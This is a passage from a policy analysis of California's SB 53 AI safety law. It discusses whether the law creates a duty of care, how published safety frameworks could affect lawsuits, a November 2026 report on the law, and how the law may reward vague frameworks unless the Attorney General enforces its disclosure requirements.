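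Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* goes further and says the catastrophic risk standard creates "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". This overstates SB 53, which does not require developers to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe and mentions "due care" only in its findings. Courts can evaluate whether a company followed its framework, but a careless company could comply with the framework it wrote.

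Published frameworks may still influence lawsuits under other laws because, as Transformer pointed out, they create a public record that could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care or an industry standard. Bonta's suit already makes a related use of a company's safety assurances, alleging that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. A developer that sets an unusually high threshold could avoid violating SB 53 and still have trouble explaining to a jury why its competitors were more cautious.

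Ziosi and co-authors are broadly sympathetic to the law in their November 2026 report. They call it a critical first step that can generate evidence for later policy, but write that it "should not be" the final chapter. They include the level of detail required in frameworks among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years, and conclude that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models. These points support the idea that self-definition can be useful for a while if somebody checks the results and revises the rules. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the working group that recommended "trust but verify" and has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at OES. Both have relevant experience, but neither is a detached observer of the approach.

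SB 53 can reward vagueness, which is the main difficulty for the defenders. OpenAI described three tiers and four categories, which gave the Midas Project something definite to look for. xAI's June 2026 framework refers to tiers without defining them, so a watchdog is much less likely to catch xAI breaking a promise. A company that watched both cases might decide to promise less.

The Attorney General could weaken that incentive by bringing a case over the framework. According to the September committee analysis, the penalties cover a failure to publish a "compliant document" as well as a failure to follow one. A large developer must describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, and Bonta could argue that referring to undefined tiers does not meet that requirement. He would not have to prove that a model was dangerous or ask a court to quantify "material". If he won, other developers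 would have to explain their thresholds clearly enough for outsiders to test, though they could still set them too high.
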